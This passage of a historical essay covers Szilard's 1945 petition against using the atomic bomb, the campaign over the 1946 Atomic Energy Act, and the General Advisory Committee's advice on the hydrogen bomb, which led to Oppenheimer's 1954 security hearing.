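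| August 6 | The papers are in a secret file | A bomber drops the uranium bomb on Hiroshima |

According to Burr, Groves drafted the strike order himself. Malloy (2023) notes that the order was the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb, and that the Air Forces needed no further orders to drop more bombs.

Nichols recommended on July 25 that Groves forward the petitions to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to "proper channels". Groves instead kept the papers for a week. Gest believes Groves wanted to avoid even a remote chance of the scientists influencing Truman.

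When the papers arrived on August 1, Stimson's assistant Harrison put them in the secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the reasons in May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He saw particularly little point in sending the papers to the White House while the President was abroad.

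These are poor reasons. The Panel had reported on June 16, before the petition and the poll existed. Truman's absence was not much of an obstacle either. According to Wellerstein, Groves finished his account of the Trinity test on July 18, a courier got it to Stimson in Potsdam by July 21, and Stimson took it straight to Truman. A courier could have delivered the petition just as quickly, before Handy signed the strike order. According to the museum's account, Stimson was also still in Europe on August 1, but Gest notes that he had returned on July 30.

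Szilard had put his own copy in an envelope addressed to the President and asked that only the person authorized to open the President's mail open it. Gest found the envelope in the archives, roughly torn open and without any official receipt marks. Szilard later wrote a satirical story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which Russian occupiers try him for Hiroshima. In the story, he offers the petition in his defense, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to hand it to the head of his project.

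### What happened to the signers

Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard while the first version of the petition was circulating. On July 4 he wrote to Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell, whose family name was Lindemann, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have accused him of breaking the Espionage Act. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) reproduces the letters. Cherwell replied on July 12 that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". He said Szilard had refused to discuss a point from their own earlier work at Oxford, and had talked mostly about how to prevent an arms race.

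After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. The Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the project, told him that the end of the fighting had not changed the limits on releasing information. Groves had the petition classified "Secret" again, and Szilard asked for the reason in writing. An officer replied that he could not know what Groves was thinking, but assumed readers might conclude "there must have been some dissension in the project". The petition stayed secret until 1958.

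The Army also kept track of the other signers. Two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition and used the lists to identify the signers, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein sees the lists as a sign of continuing surveillance but found no evidence of a purge.

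The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History goes further than either of them, writing that few signers were able to continue in weapons work after the war. It gives no names or numbers, and it attributes some of the departures to the signers' own moral objections. Departure dates prove little by themselves, since many scientists went back to universities when the war ended. Wigner, one of the most prominent signers, became research director of the Clinton Laboratories in 1946. Gest received a certificate from Stimson, dated the day of the Hiroshima bombing, thanking him for his work on the bomb, and then returned to graduate school. Officials clearly collected the information they would have needed to punish signers, but the claim that signers lost their jobs because of the petition remains unproven. Testing it properly would require comparing signers with colleagues in similar posts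 who had not signed.

### Was Truman deciding anything?

If a courier had handed Truman the petition at Potsdam on July 23, its effect would have depended partly on whether he still considered the use of the bomb undecided.

Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz argue that Truman made "a real decision", choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Alperovitz relies partly on Japanese cables that American intelligence decoded in July, which showed that the Emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war. He thinks Truman and his advisers knew that softer terms and a Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender.

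Barton Bernstein finds that Truman "never questioned" the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Groves's biographer Robert Norris calls Truman's choice "a decision not to override previous plans". Groves himself compared Truman to a little boy on a toboggan, who could have said no but never had an opportunity to say yes. While researching their 1963 magazine article, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, Knebel and Bailey searched the project's secret files and found no sign that Truman ever made an affirmative decision to use the bomb.

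The documents support Bernstein and Norris on the bomb itself, but Truman did make choices about the surrender terms. A draft of the Allied proclamation to Japan had promised that the Emperor could stay, and Byrnes was inclined to drop the promise. Stimson tried to save it on July 24, but Truman would say only that diplomats could give the Japanese that assurance later.

Szilard's petition was mainly about surrender terms, and Truman could have replied that he was already doing what the signers asked. The Potsdam Declaration of July 26 publicly demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender, said its soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. Japan's prime minister said his government would ignore it. The signers could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough because they did not mention the Emperor, but the petition did not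 mention him either.

The Oak Ridge texts would have been harder to answer, because the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, but no record from July 1945 appears to confirm this.

### The "purely military" target

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argued that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. Stimson wanted to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the target list. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima to get his way. Truman agreed to spare Kyoto and came away believing the bomb would hit a military installation.

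The main evidence is Truman's private journal, where he wrote on July 25 that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and that the target would be "a purely military one". In a radio address on August 9, which Bunk's *A 'Purely Military' Target?* reproduces, he called Hiroshima "a military base". Wellerstein also doubts that Truman knew a second bomb would follow so soon. The schedule Stimson showed him on July 24 covered only the plutonium design, so it listed one bomb for early August and left out the uranium bomb. On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing and that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

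Bernstein and Richard Frank read the journal differently, and think Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. The radio address is weak evidence, because any government would want to describe its target as military. The order to stop is stronger evidence, but Japan had offered to surrender that same day, so Truman had much less to lose by stopping than he would have had in July. Stimson had also told Truman on June 6 that he had doubts about bombing whole cities, which should have made Truman wonder about Hiroshima. Still, Wellerstein's account explains both the journal and the timing of the order, and Truman seems more likely than not to have been at least badly confused.

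If so, the first version of the petition could have corrected him, because it referred to "the destruction of Japanese cities by means of atomic bombs". Szilard, who could not have known about Truman's confusion, revised the petition to win more signatures. He changed the phrase to "attacks by atomic bombs" and mentioned cities only when he described the danger of a future war. A president who believed that Hiroshima was a base could have read the whole final version without learning otherwise.

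Even a fully informed Truman would probably not have stopped the first bomb. *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes Bernstein, who finds it hard to believe that any major power would have chosen not to use the bomb in 1945. One blunt objection apparently did reach Truman, a letter from O. C. Brewster, who was involved in producing the bomb. Brewster wrote that "this thing must not be permitted to exist on earth", but nothing in the files suggests that the letter changed Truman's mind.

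A smaller change is easier to imagine. Truman had already altered the target list once at Stimson's urging, and he might have done so again. The signers had also asked him to make the decision personally, and he might have insisted on approving each bomb himself, as he did from August 10. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the attack on Nagasaki.

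But Truman would probably not have read the petition by itself, since Nichols wanted comments to go with it. Nichols did not specify what the comments should say, but in the same letter he assured Groves that the scientists' papers, taken together, generally supported the plan to use the bomb. Groves could easily have told Truman the same.

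## Why did scientists have more success with the 1946 Atomic Energy Act?

Two months after Hiroshima, many of the same scientists objected to a government bill on who would run atomic energy in peacetime, and this time they helped to defeat it. In July 1946 Congress instead passed a law that put a civilian agency in charge, as the scientists wanted, but also imposed secrecy rules that many of them had opposed.

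### The May-Johnson bill

War Department lawyers drafted the original bill with help from Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Groves assumed that Congress would basically do what the Army recommended.

The bill would have created a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it day to day. Military officers could hold both full-time posts. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), the commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information, authority over research on any scale that involved splitting or transmuting atoms, and the power to declare any information secret. Anyone who broke a security rule could get ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.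 Passing on information with intent to endanger the country could bring thirty years and a $300,000 fine.

Szilard brought copies of the bill to the Met Lab around October 9, and the Chicago scientists met that evening to discuss it. Some expected the administrator to be an Army man and his deputy a Navy man, with part-time commissioners too busy elsewhere to overrule them. The penalties alarmed people too, but Drueding finds that they worried most that the bill made no allowance for a future agreement on international control and barely covered peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a foreign scientist would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

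Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence disagreed. On October 11 they said in a telegram meant for publication that the country needed a law quickly so that research could continue, and that well-informed people had prepared this one. Oppenheimer also thought that a domestic law would give international negotiations something to build on. He does not seem to have studied the bill closely. The following week he told a congressional committee that he did not know much about it, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill" and a wise commission would have great freedom. The scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge worried that the commission might not be wise. Compton, the fourth member of the wartime Scientific Panel, did not sign the telegram because he objected to the security provisions.

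Drueding attributes the split to the groups' different wartime experiences. The senior advisers had worked with generals and officials for years and trusted them. The staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalization and did not want more of it. Los Alamos scientists could talk fairly freely inside their laboratory, so they were more willing to believe Oppenheimer that public opposition would do harm. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when the bill arrived, wrote home that "these worthy men were duped". According to a rumor at the time, Groves had described the bill to the Panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control, but nobody has substantiated it.

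### How the scientists organized

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed associations soon after Hiroshima, but at the War Department's request they said little in public for two months, until the bill prompted them to speak out. May had allowed only one day of hearings, October 9, and heard from Groves, Bush, Conant and the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that Szilard, Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby, and May agreed to a second day on October 18. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill, and Szilard submitted a petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

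By October 31, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. The senior advisers stayed out, and most members were young. Only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, helped with legal arguments. Scientists wrote for magazines, gave lectures and visited congressmen. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They had little need to, since they could argue about who should run atomic energy without revealing secrets.

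They also found allies who represented many more voters than the laboratories did, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California argued that the public needed to know more before Congress acted. The scientists were not unanimous. Oppenheimer and two hundred people from universities and research institutions in the Los Angeles area signed an open letter supporting the bill.

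In the week of October 22, May's committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" in Time's words, began to trim the commission's powers and soften the security provisions. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* recounts that Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a parliamentary maneuver to hold the bill up in the Senate. Truman began to withdraw his support in November, after one of his officials, John Snyder, had given him a list of the bill's faults, such as its neglect of peaceful research. By December the bill had no chance in the Senate.

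### The McMahon bill

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile become chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy. Condon advised the committee, most of its main witnesses were scientists, and they taught the senators some basic physics. On December 20 McMahon introduced a bill that met all of the scientists' main objections. Truman publicly backed a civilian commission on January 31.

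Groves opposed the new bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought its security provisions were weak, disliked the small role it gave the military, and wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the weapons. He also argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners.

On February 16, 1946, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing secrets to the Soviet Union, including information about the bomb. Wellerstein says Groves leaked the story to the press. Groves was not very worried about what the spies had learned, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. Groves also complained publicly of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". Letters to Congress supporting McMahon's bill dwindled to a small number.

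In March Vandenberg, whose delay had helped the scientists in the autumn, proposed a military board with the right to look into everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and met General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who favored limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment. The new Military Liaison Committee would deal only with military applications of atomic energy, and the commission would have to keep it "fully informed".

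The scientists had less success with secrecy. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* quotes a section of the December bill that let anyone freely share "basic scientific information". Quist explains that basic science proved difficult to separate from the technical information that Congress wanted to restrict. In April the section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", which made atomic information secret unless the commission released it. This was the origin of "Restricted Data", the legal category of information that is "born classified".

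The Senate passed the bill on June 1. The House passed it on July 20, 265 to 79, with 71 amendments. Negotiators from the two chambers removed the House's provision for military men on the commission. They kept the House's requirement that the FBI investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data, and its maximum penalty of death or life imprisonment. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1.

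| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could hold the two full-time posts | No formal role | Military Liaison Committee |
| Information | Commission could make anything secret | Basic science free, some limits on technical information | Nearly all atomic information secret until declassified |
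| Heaviest penalty | Thirty years and $300,000 | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death or life imprisonment |

### How much did they win?

The campaign exaggerated the difference between the bills by presenting the choice as one between military and civilian control. Under the May-Johnson bill, the President would have appointed the administrator and deputy with the Senate's consent, and neither had to be a military officer. Drueding concludes that the bill was "not an overt power-grab for military control". Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge said that the commission and the administrator would not be responsible to the President or anyone else, although by Drueding's account the President could dismiss them in the national interest. The law that the scientists helped to pass carried a heavier maximum penalty for secrecy violations than the bill they had defeated.

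Still, the two bills differed in substance. Part-time commissioners would probably have left most decisions to the two full-time officials, and the Act ruled out military officers in charge. Groves fought over the commissioners' hours and the custody of weapons, which he would have had little reason to do if both bills had given the military the same influence. He lost on both points. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. It kept custody of almost the entire stockpile under Truman, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly every weapon.

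The Harvard physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied Congress for full civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson that the final bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". He expected strong military influence on the commission and thought much would depend on whom Truman appointed. Truman made David Lilienthal chairman. Lilienthal was a civilian administrator who wanted a fairly liberal approach to nuclear technology. The other commissioners included the Los Alamos physicist Bacher and Rear Admiral Lewis Strauss.

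The scientists helped reverse the decision on who would run atomic energy. Truman signed a different law from the one he had asked for, and their protests are a documented cause, along with Vandenberg's delay, Snyder's advice and McMahon's wish to make atomic energy his issue. They lost on secrecy. The Act made a security clearance a legal condition of access to Restricted Data, and from 1947, Drueding writes, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes had growing trouble getting clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued Condon for years over alleged links to spies. It never proved anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. By 1950, money problems and political pressure had largely shut the movement down.

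The scientists' larger aim, international control of atomic energy, had already failed. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that 515 scientists at Harvard and MIT called for it in November 1945, but they did not propose a plan. A State Department group with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist produced one in March 1946, under which a United Nations agency would control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it, and no country would have nuclear weapons. In June, the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version that let the United States keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any. The Soviet government wanted the United States to disarm first and refused international inspection. The talks were deadlocked by the spring of 1948. Wellerstein doubts that any amount of good faith would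 have persuaded Stalin, who was secretly building a bomb and would have had to open a closed society to inspectors.

### Why 1946 went better than 1945

The best-supported explanation is that the scientists had access to Congress. May reopened his hearings largely because of their protests, and his committee began rewriting the bill while the protests were arriving. A bill also had to pass both chambers, so one well-placed senator could stall it, whereas the order to bomb Japan needed only the approval of Stimson and Marshall. The failure of international control supports this explanation. The scientists appealed to the same public in the same months, but the outcome depended partly on Moscow, where they had nobody to lobby.

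The campaign was possible because the public knew about the bomb. The League of Women Voters, for example, could oppose the plan only because it had heard of it. The scientists also had the most success while Congress was receiving many letters, and they lost ground after the letters stopped in February. This suggests that public support mattered, but the spy story also frightened congressmen directly, and the two effects are hard to separate.

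Time alone mattered less. The petition reached Stimson's office five days before Hiroshima, while the struggle over the Act lasted ten months. But Franck had delivered his committee's report eight weeks before Hiroshima, and the committee never got an answer. In October 1945 the scientists gained time by putting pressure on Congress, which they could not have done in June. Delay later hurt them, because the McMahon bill's section on free scientific information might have survived if the bill had passed before the Canadian arrests.

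The wartime chain of command clearly mattered in July 1945, when Groves could hold the petition for a week. In October he could only testify like any other witness. The Army still ran the laboratories, and its secrecy rules still applied. A War Department request had kept the scientists quiet for two months, and Oppenheimer's assurances restrained Los Alamos for longer. But Congress was now making the decision, and the Army could not stop the scientists from going to it.

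The scientists' request in 1946 was also easier to grant than their request in 1945, when they wanted officials to hold back a weapon that those officials hoped would end the war. This time they wanted different people to run the program, and the government could agree to that without giving up any bombs. The Act put the AEC in charge of making more bombs, and in July, the month Congress passed it, the Navy and Army set off two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

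## What did Oppenheimer's clearance hearing do to advisers who disagreed?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of senior scientists and engineers. Its members had the secret information that the Chicago scientists had lacked in 1945, and officials asked for their opinion. In October 1949 the committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an urgent program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it three months later. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his advice on the bomb. The hearing ended his work for the government, but whether it silenced other advisers is much less certain.

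### The advice of October 1949

Physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942 without finding a workable design, and they gave it little attention after the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites Teller's recollection that only three senior physicists worked on the bomb between 1947 and 1949, none for more than eight months.

The first Soviet atomic test changed that. On October 5, 1949, AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss called for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bombs. Five days later, Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator McMahon that for the first time they feared the United States could lose a war. McMahon now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the AEC.

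The AEC asked the GAC whether to pursue the Super, what it would be worth to the military, and how many fission bombs the country would have to give up for it. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October, while the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them the Super's chief value would be psychological.

Conant, now a committee member, opposed the bomb on moral grounds from the start. Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, thought the committee might well have favored the bomb without Conant's opposition. Oppenheimer had been less sure than Conant, writing to him on October 21 that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he thought it dangerous to treat the Super as the way to save the country.

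The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained the technical problem of building a hydrogen bomb in its report of October 30. A fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a still heavier form that reactors had to produce. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and finding a good one might take many tests. Even so, the members gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

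They were also unsure that the Super would be good value. Lee DuBridge, a member and the president of Caltech, compared it with fission bombs in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought 30 fission bombs could do the job of one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four fission bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could produce four more. The country would give up eight bombs to get the effect of 30. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge judged the Super two to three times cheaper for the same destruction, a far smaller advantage than its energy suggested.

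The committee objected to the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds because of how powerful it could be. Its deuterium fuel was cheap, and adding more made a bigger explosion, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power. No military target was large enough to need such a weapon. The committee wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

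All eight members agreed that an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb would be wrong at that moment, but they disagreed about what the country should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others signed a majority annex that called for giving up the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. By not building one, they added, the country could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

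Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that used harsher language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more cautious proposal. They wanted the President to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong and to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

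The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, it asked for more fissionable material, faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a test of the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

Galison and Bernstein find gaps in the reasoning of the report, which the committee wrote in a weekend. The majority thought it safe to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did, while Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need one if the Soviets had one, and neither side answered the other. The members also didn't explain why the committee had supported slow research on the same weapon since 1947.

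### How Truman decided

The five AEC commissioners split too. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) contains the memorandum they sent Truman on November 9 and Lilienthal's covering letter. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the Smyth Report, recommended against developing the Super at that time. Smyth argued that the country could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

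The commissioners agreed on most of the facts. They told Truman that the Soviets could probably develop the hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the Americans, and that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy.

Supporters of the bomb also wrote to Truman. McMahon asked what moral difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Strauss wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back for moral reasons.

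The *Washington Post* revealed the debate on November 18, and Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. The ban hurt the opponents more than the supporters. Members of Congress and scientists with no advisory post, such as Harold Urey, could still demand the bomb publicly. The GAC's members could not appeal to voters the way scientists had in 1946.

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. Johnson wanted to build it and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson's vote mattered most. After talking with Oppenheimer, Acheson wondered aloud how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. By late January, Smyth and Pike were wavering. On January 31, 1950, Acheson and Johnson, with a reluctant Lilienthal, recommended going ahead, and Truman approved in a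 seven-minute meeting. He announced that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a poll taken that week, 73 percent of Americans approved of building it.

The next day Truman learned of Fuchs's spying. On March 10 he secretly ordered preparations to mass-produce hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew how to make one.

The GAC's advice had no traceable effect on Truman's decision, even though its members had information, three months and a formal invitation to speak. Access alone therefore does not explain when dissent succeeds. Galison and Bernstein consider the outcome virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his trust in Acheson, and the pressure from Congress and the public. When Lilienthal gave the GAC the news, he found the meeting "like a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them to stay, and they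 did.

### From the old design to a workable bomb

For the next year the technical doubts looked justified. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, had refused to work on the bomb because he thought it morally wrong. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he agreed to consult, still hoping the bomb would prove impossible.

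In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach. X-rays from a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel to a very high density, whereas earlier designs had relied on heating it. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet", and by Teller's account he "warmly supported" it at a meeting that June. Bethe joined the work in earnest because if the Americans could build the bomb, the Soviets could too.

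Galison and Bernstein use this history to argue that scientists did not divide into two fixed camps. Oppenheimer recommended vigorous postwar research on the Super in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, supported modest work from 1947, opposed the bomb in 1949 and backed the new design in 1951. In 1952 he joined Vannevar Bush on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first full-scale test, hoping for a Soviet-American ban on such tests. The panel found no support in Washington, and the test took place that November.

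Many of Oppenheimer's critics believed that his 1949 advice had endangered the country. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested that belief in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by working out what might have happened if Truman had followed the GAC. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs.

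| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

York's dates depend on the Soviet test of August 1953, which involved some fusion but was not a true superbomb. Its yield was probably smaller than the 500 kilotons of a fission bomb the United States had tested the year before, so the Soviets would have caught up without taking the lead. York expected the test to set off a large American program with better computers and more data than the 1950 program had. He also expected slower Soviet progress without the American test of 1952, which had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed and may have given them clues through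 its fallout.

York concluded that following the GAC's advice would almost surely not have led to disaster. Even in his worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within months of each other, and the United States would have had far more fission bombs. He thought the chance of avoiding the superbomb altogether was much less than even. His reasoning is careful, but it relies on dates that nobody knew in 1949 and on the Americans reacting quickly in 1953. The GAC was probably right that the country could safely wait. Its hope of setting an example looks weaker, because York found that both countries had started urgent programs at about the same time.

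### How the advice became an accusation

Supporters of the bomb suspected Oppenheimer of obstructing it after Truman's decision. In early 1951 Strauss compared relying on him to giving a military campaign to "a commander who did not want to fight". In the spring of 1952 Urey and two Berkeley chemists, Kenneth Pitzer and Wendell Latimer, urged Truman not to reappoint him to the GAC. Pitzer told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller told the FBI that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal but hoped he would lose his advisory posts.

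The terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ended that summer, and Truman did not reappoint them. So three of the six men who had signed the majority annex left the committee without any charge or hearing. Oppenheimer remained a consultant to the AEC and kept his clearance.

In July 1953 Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). After the Soviet test in August he sent for Oppenheimer's security file. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen* records Borden's claim that he consulted nobody at the AEC before sending the letter. According to the AEC, the FBI circulated the letter on November 30 with a summary of its own file, and the commissioners voted unanimously on December 10 to begin proceedings.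 The commissioners included Smyth, who later took Oppenheimer's side.

Kenneth Nichols, who had handled the Szilard petition for Groves in 1945, was now the AEC's general manager. Nichols (1953) suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on December 23 in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*. Most of the letter concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and causes before and during the war. The last allegations concerned the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly opposed the bomb on moral and political grounds, claimed it was not feasible, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. He had also allegedly sent the GAC's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project.

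Nichols's letter listed an adviser's opinion among the reasons to doubt Oppenheimer's "veracity, conduct and even [his] loyalty". The charge about feasibility was also misleading, because the letter itself quoted the GAC's estimate of a better than even chance of success.

Oppenheimer could resign as a consultant or ask for a hearing. The Los Alamos archivist Jaeggli (2022) recounts in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* that Strauss gave Oppenheimer one evening to choose. He refused to resign. In his formal answer the following March, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he wrote that he could not accept "the suggestion that I am unfit for public service".

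### The hearing

The hearing ran in private from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the three-member board, which also included the businessman Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. They heard 40 witnesses, including Oppenheimer.

The AEC later maintained that the hearing had been just, because Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. But the board had an FBI file of about 3,000 pages, while Oppenheimer could not see the classified evidence against him because the AEC had suspended his clearance. Jaeggli writes that his lawyers did not know in advance which witnesses the other side would call. Citing the biography *American Prometheus*, she also writes that Strauss had ordered illegal wiretaps on Oppenheimer's telephones.

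Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed extracts from the transcript in which the AEC's counsel, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer closely about the GAC's 1949 advice. Oppenheimer said that the GAC had not meant to oppose the bomb permanently. Robb read him the majority's sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced" and asked whether that opposed only a crash program. Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program."

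Robb then asked about Seaborg, the absent member. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not known Seaborg's view. Robb produced a letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting. In it, Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude "that we should not" make one. Oppenheimer admitted that his testimony had been untrue and said he had not remembered the letter.

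The most damaging evidence concerned Oppenheimer's wartime dealings with security officers, not the hydrogen bomb. In late 1942 or early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that a man named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited about eight months to tell security officers, and then told Colonel Boris Pash an invented story about three approaches. He withheld Chevalier's name until December 1943, when Groves ordered him to give it. At the hearing he agreed that what he had told Pash was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies".

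Oppenheimer explained that he had been "an idiot". He may have been protecting his brother Frank, a former Communist. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, in December 1943 Colonel John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, had given FBI officials a version of the story that involved Frank, but by 1954 even the FBI's specialist could not explain the reference in the files.

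Groves testified for Oppenheimer and defended choosing him to run Los Alamos, but under cross-examination he said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1954 rules as he read them. Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the GAC, told the board that the country already had the atomic bomb and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?"

Few statements at the hearing came closer than Teller's to treating bad advice as a security risk. He said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. He also said the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work his moral support in 1945. *The Oppenheimer Affair* quotes him as saying he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added that if the question was one of wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant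 clearance.

Galison and Bernstein compared the witnesses' testimony with their positions on the hydrogen bomb in 1949. All eight who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb, but so had five who testified for him, including Dean and the mathematician John von Neumann. People could therefore disagree with his advice without thinking him a security risk.

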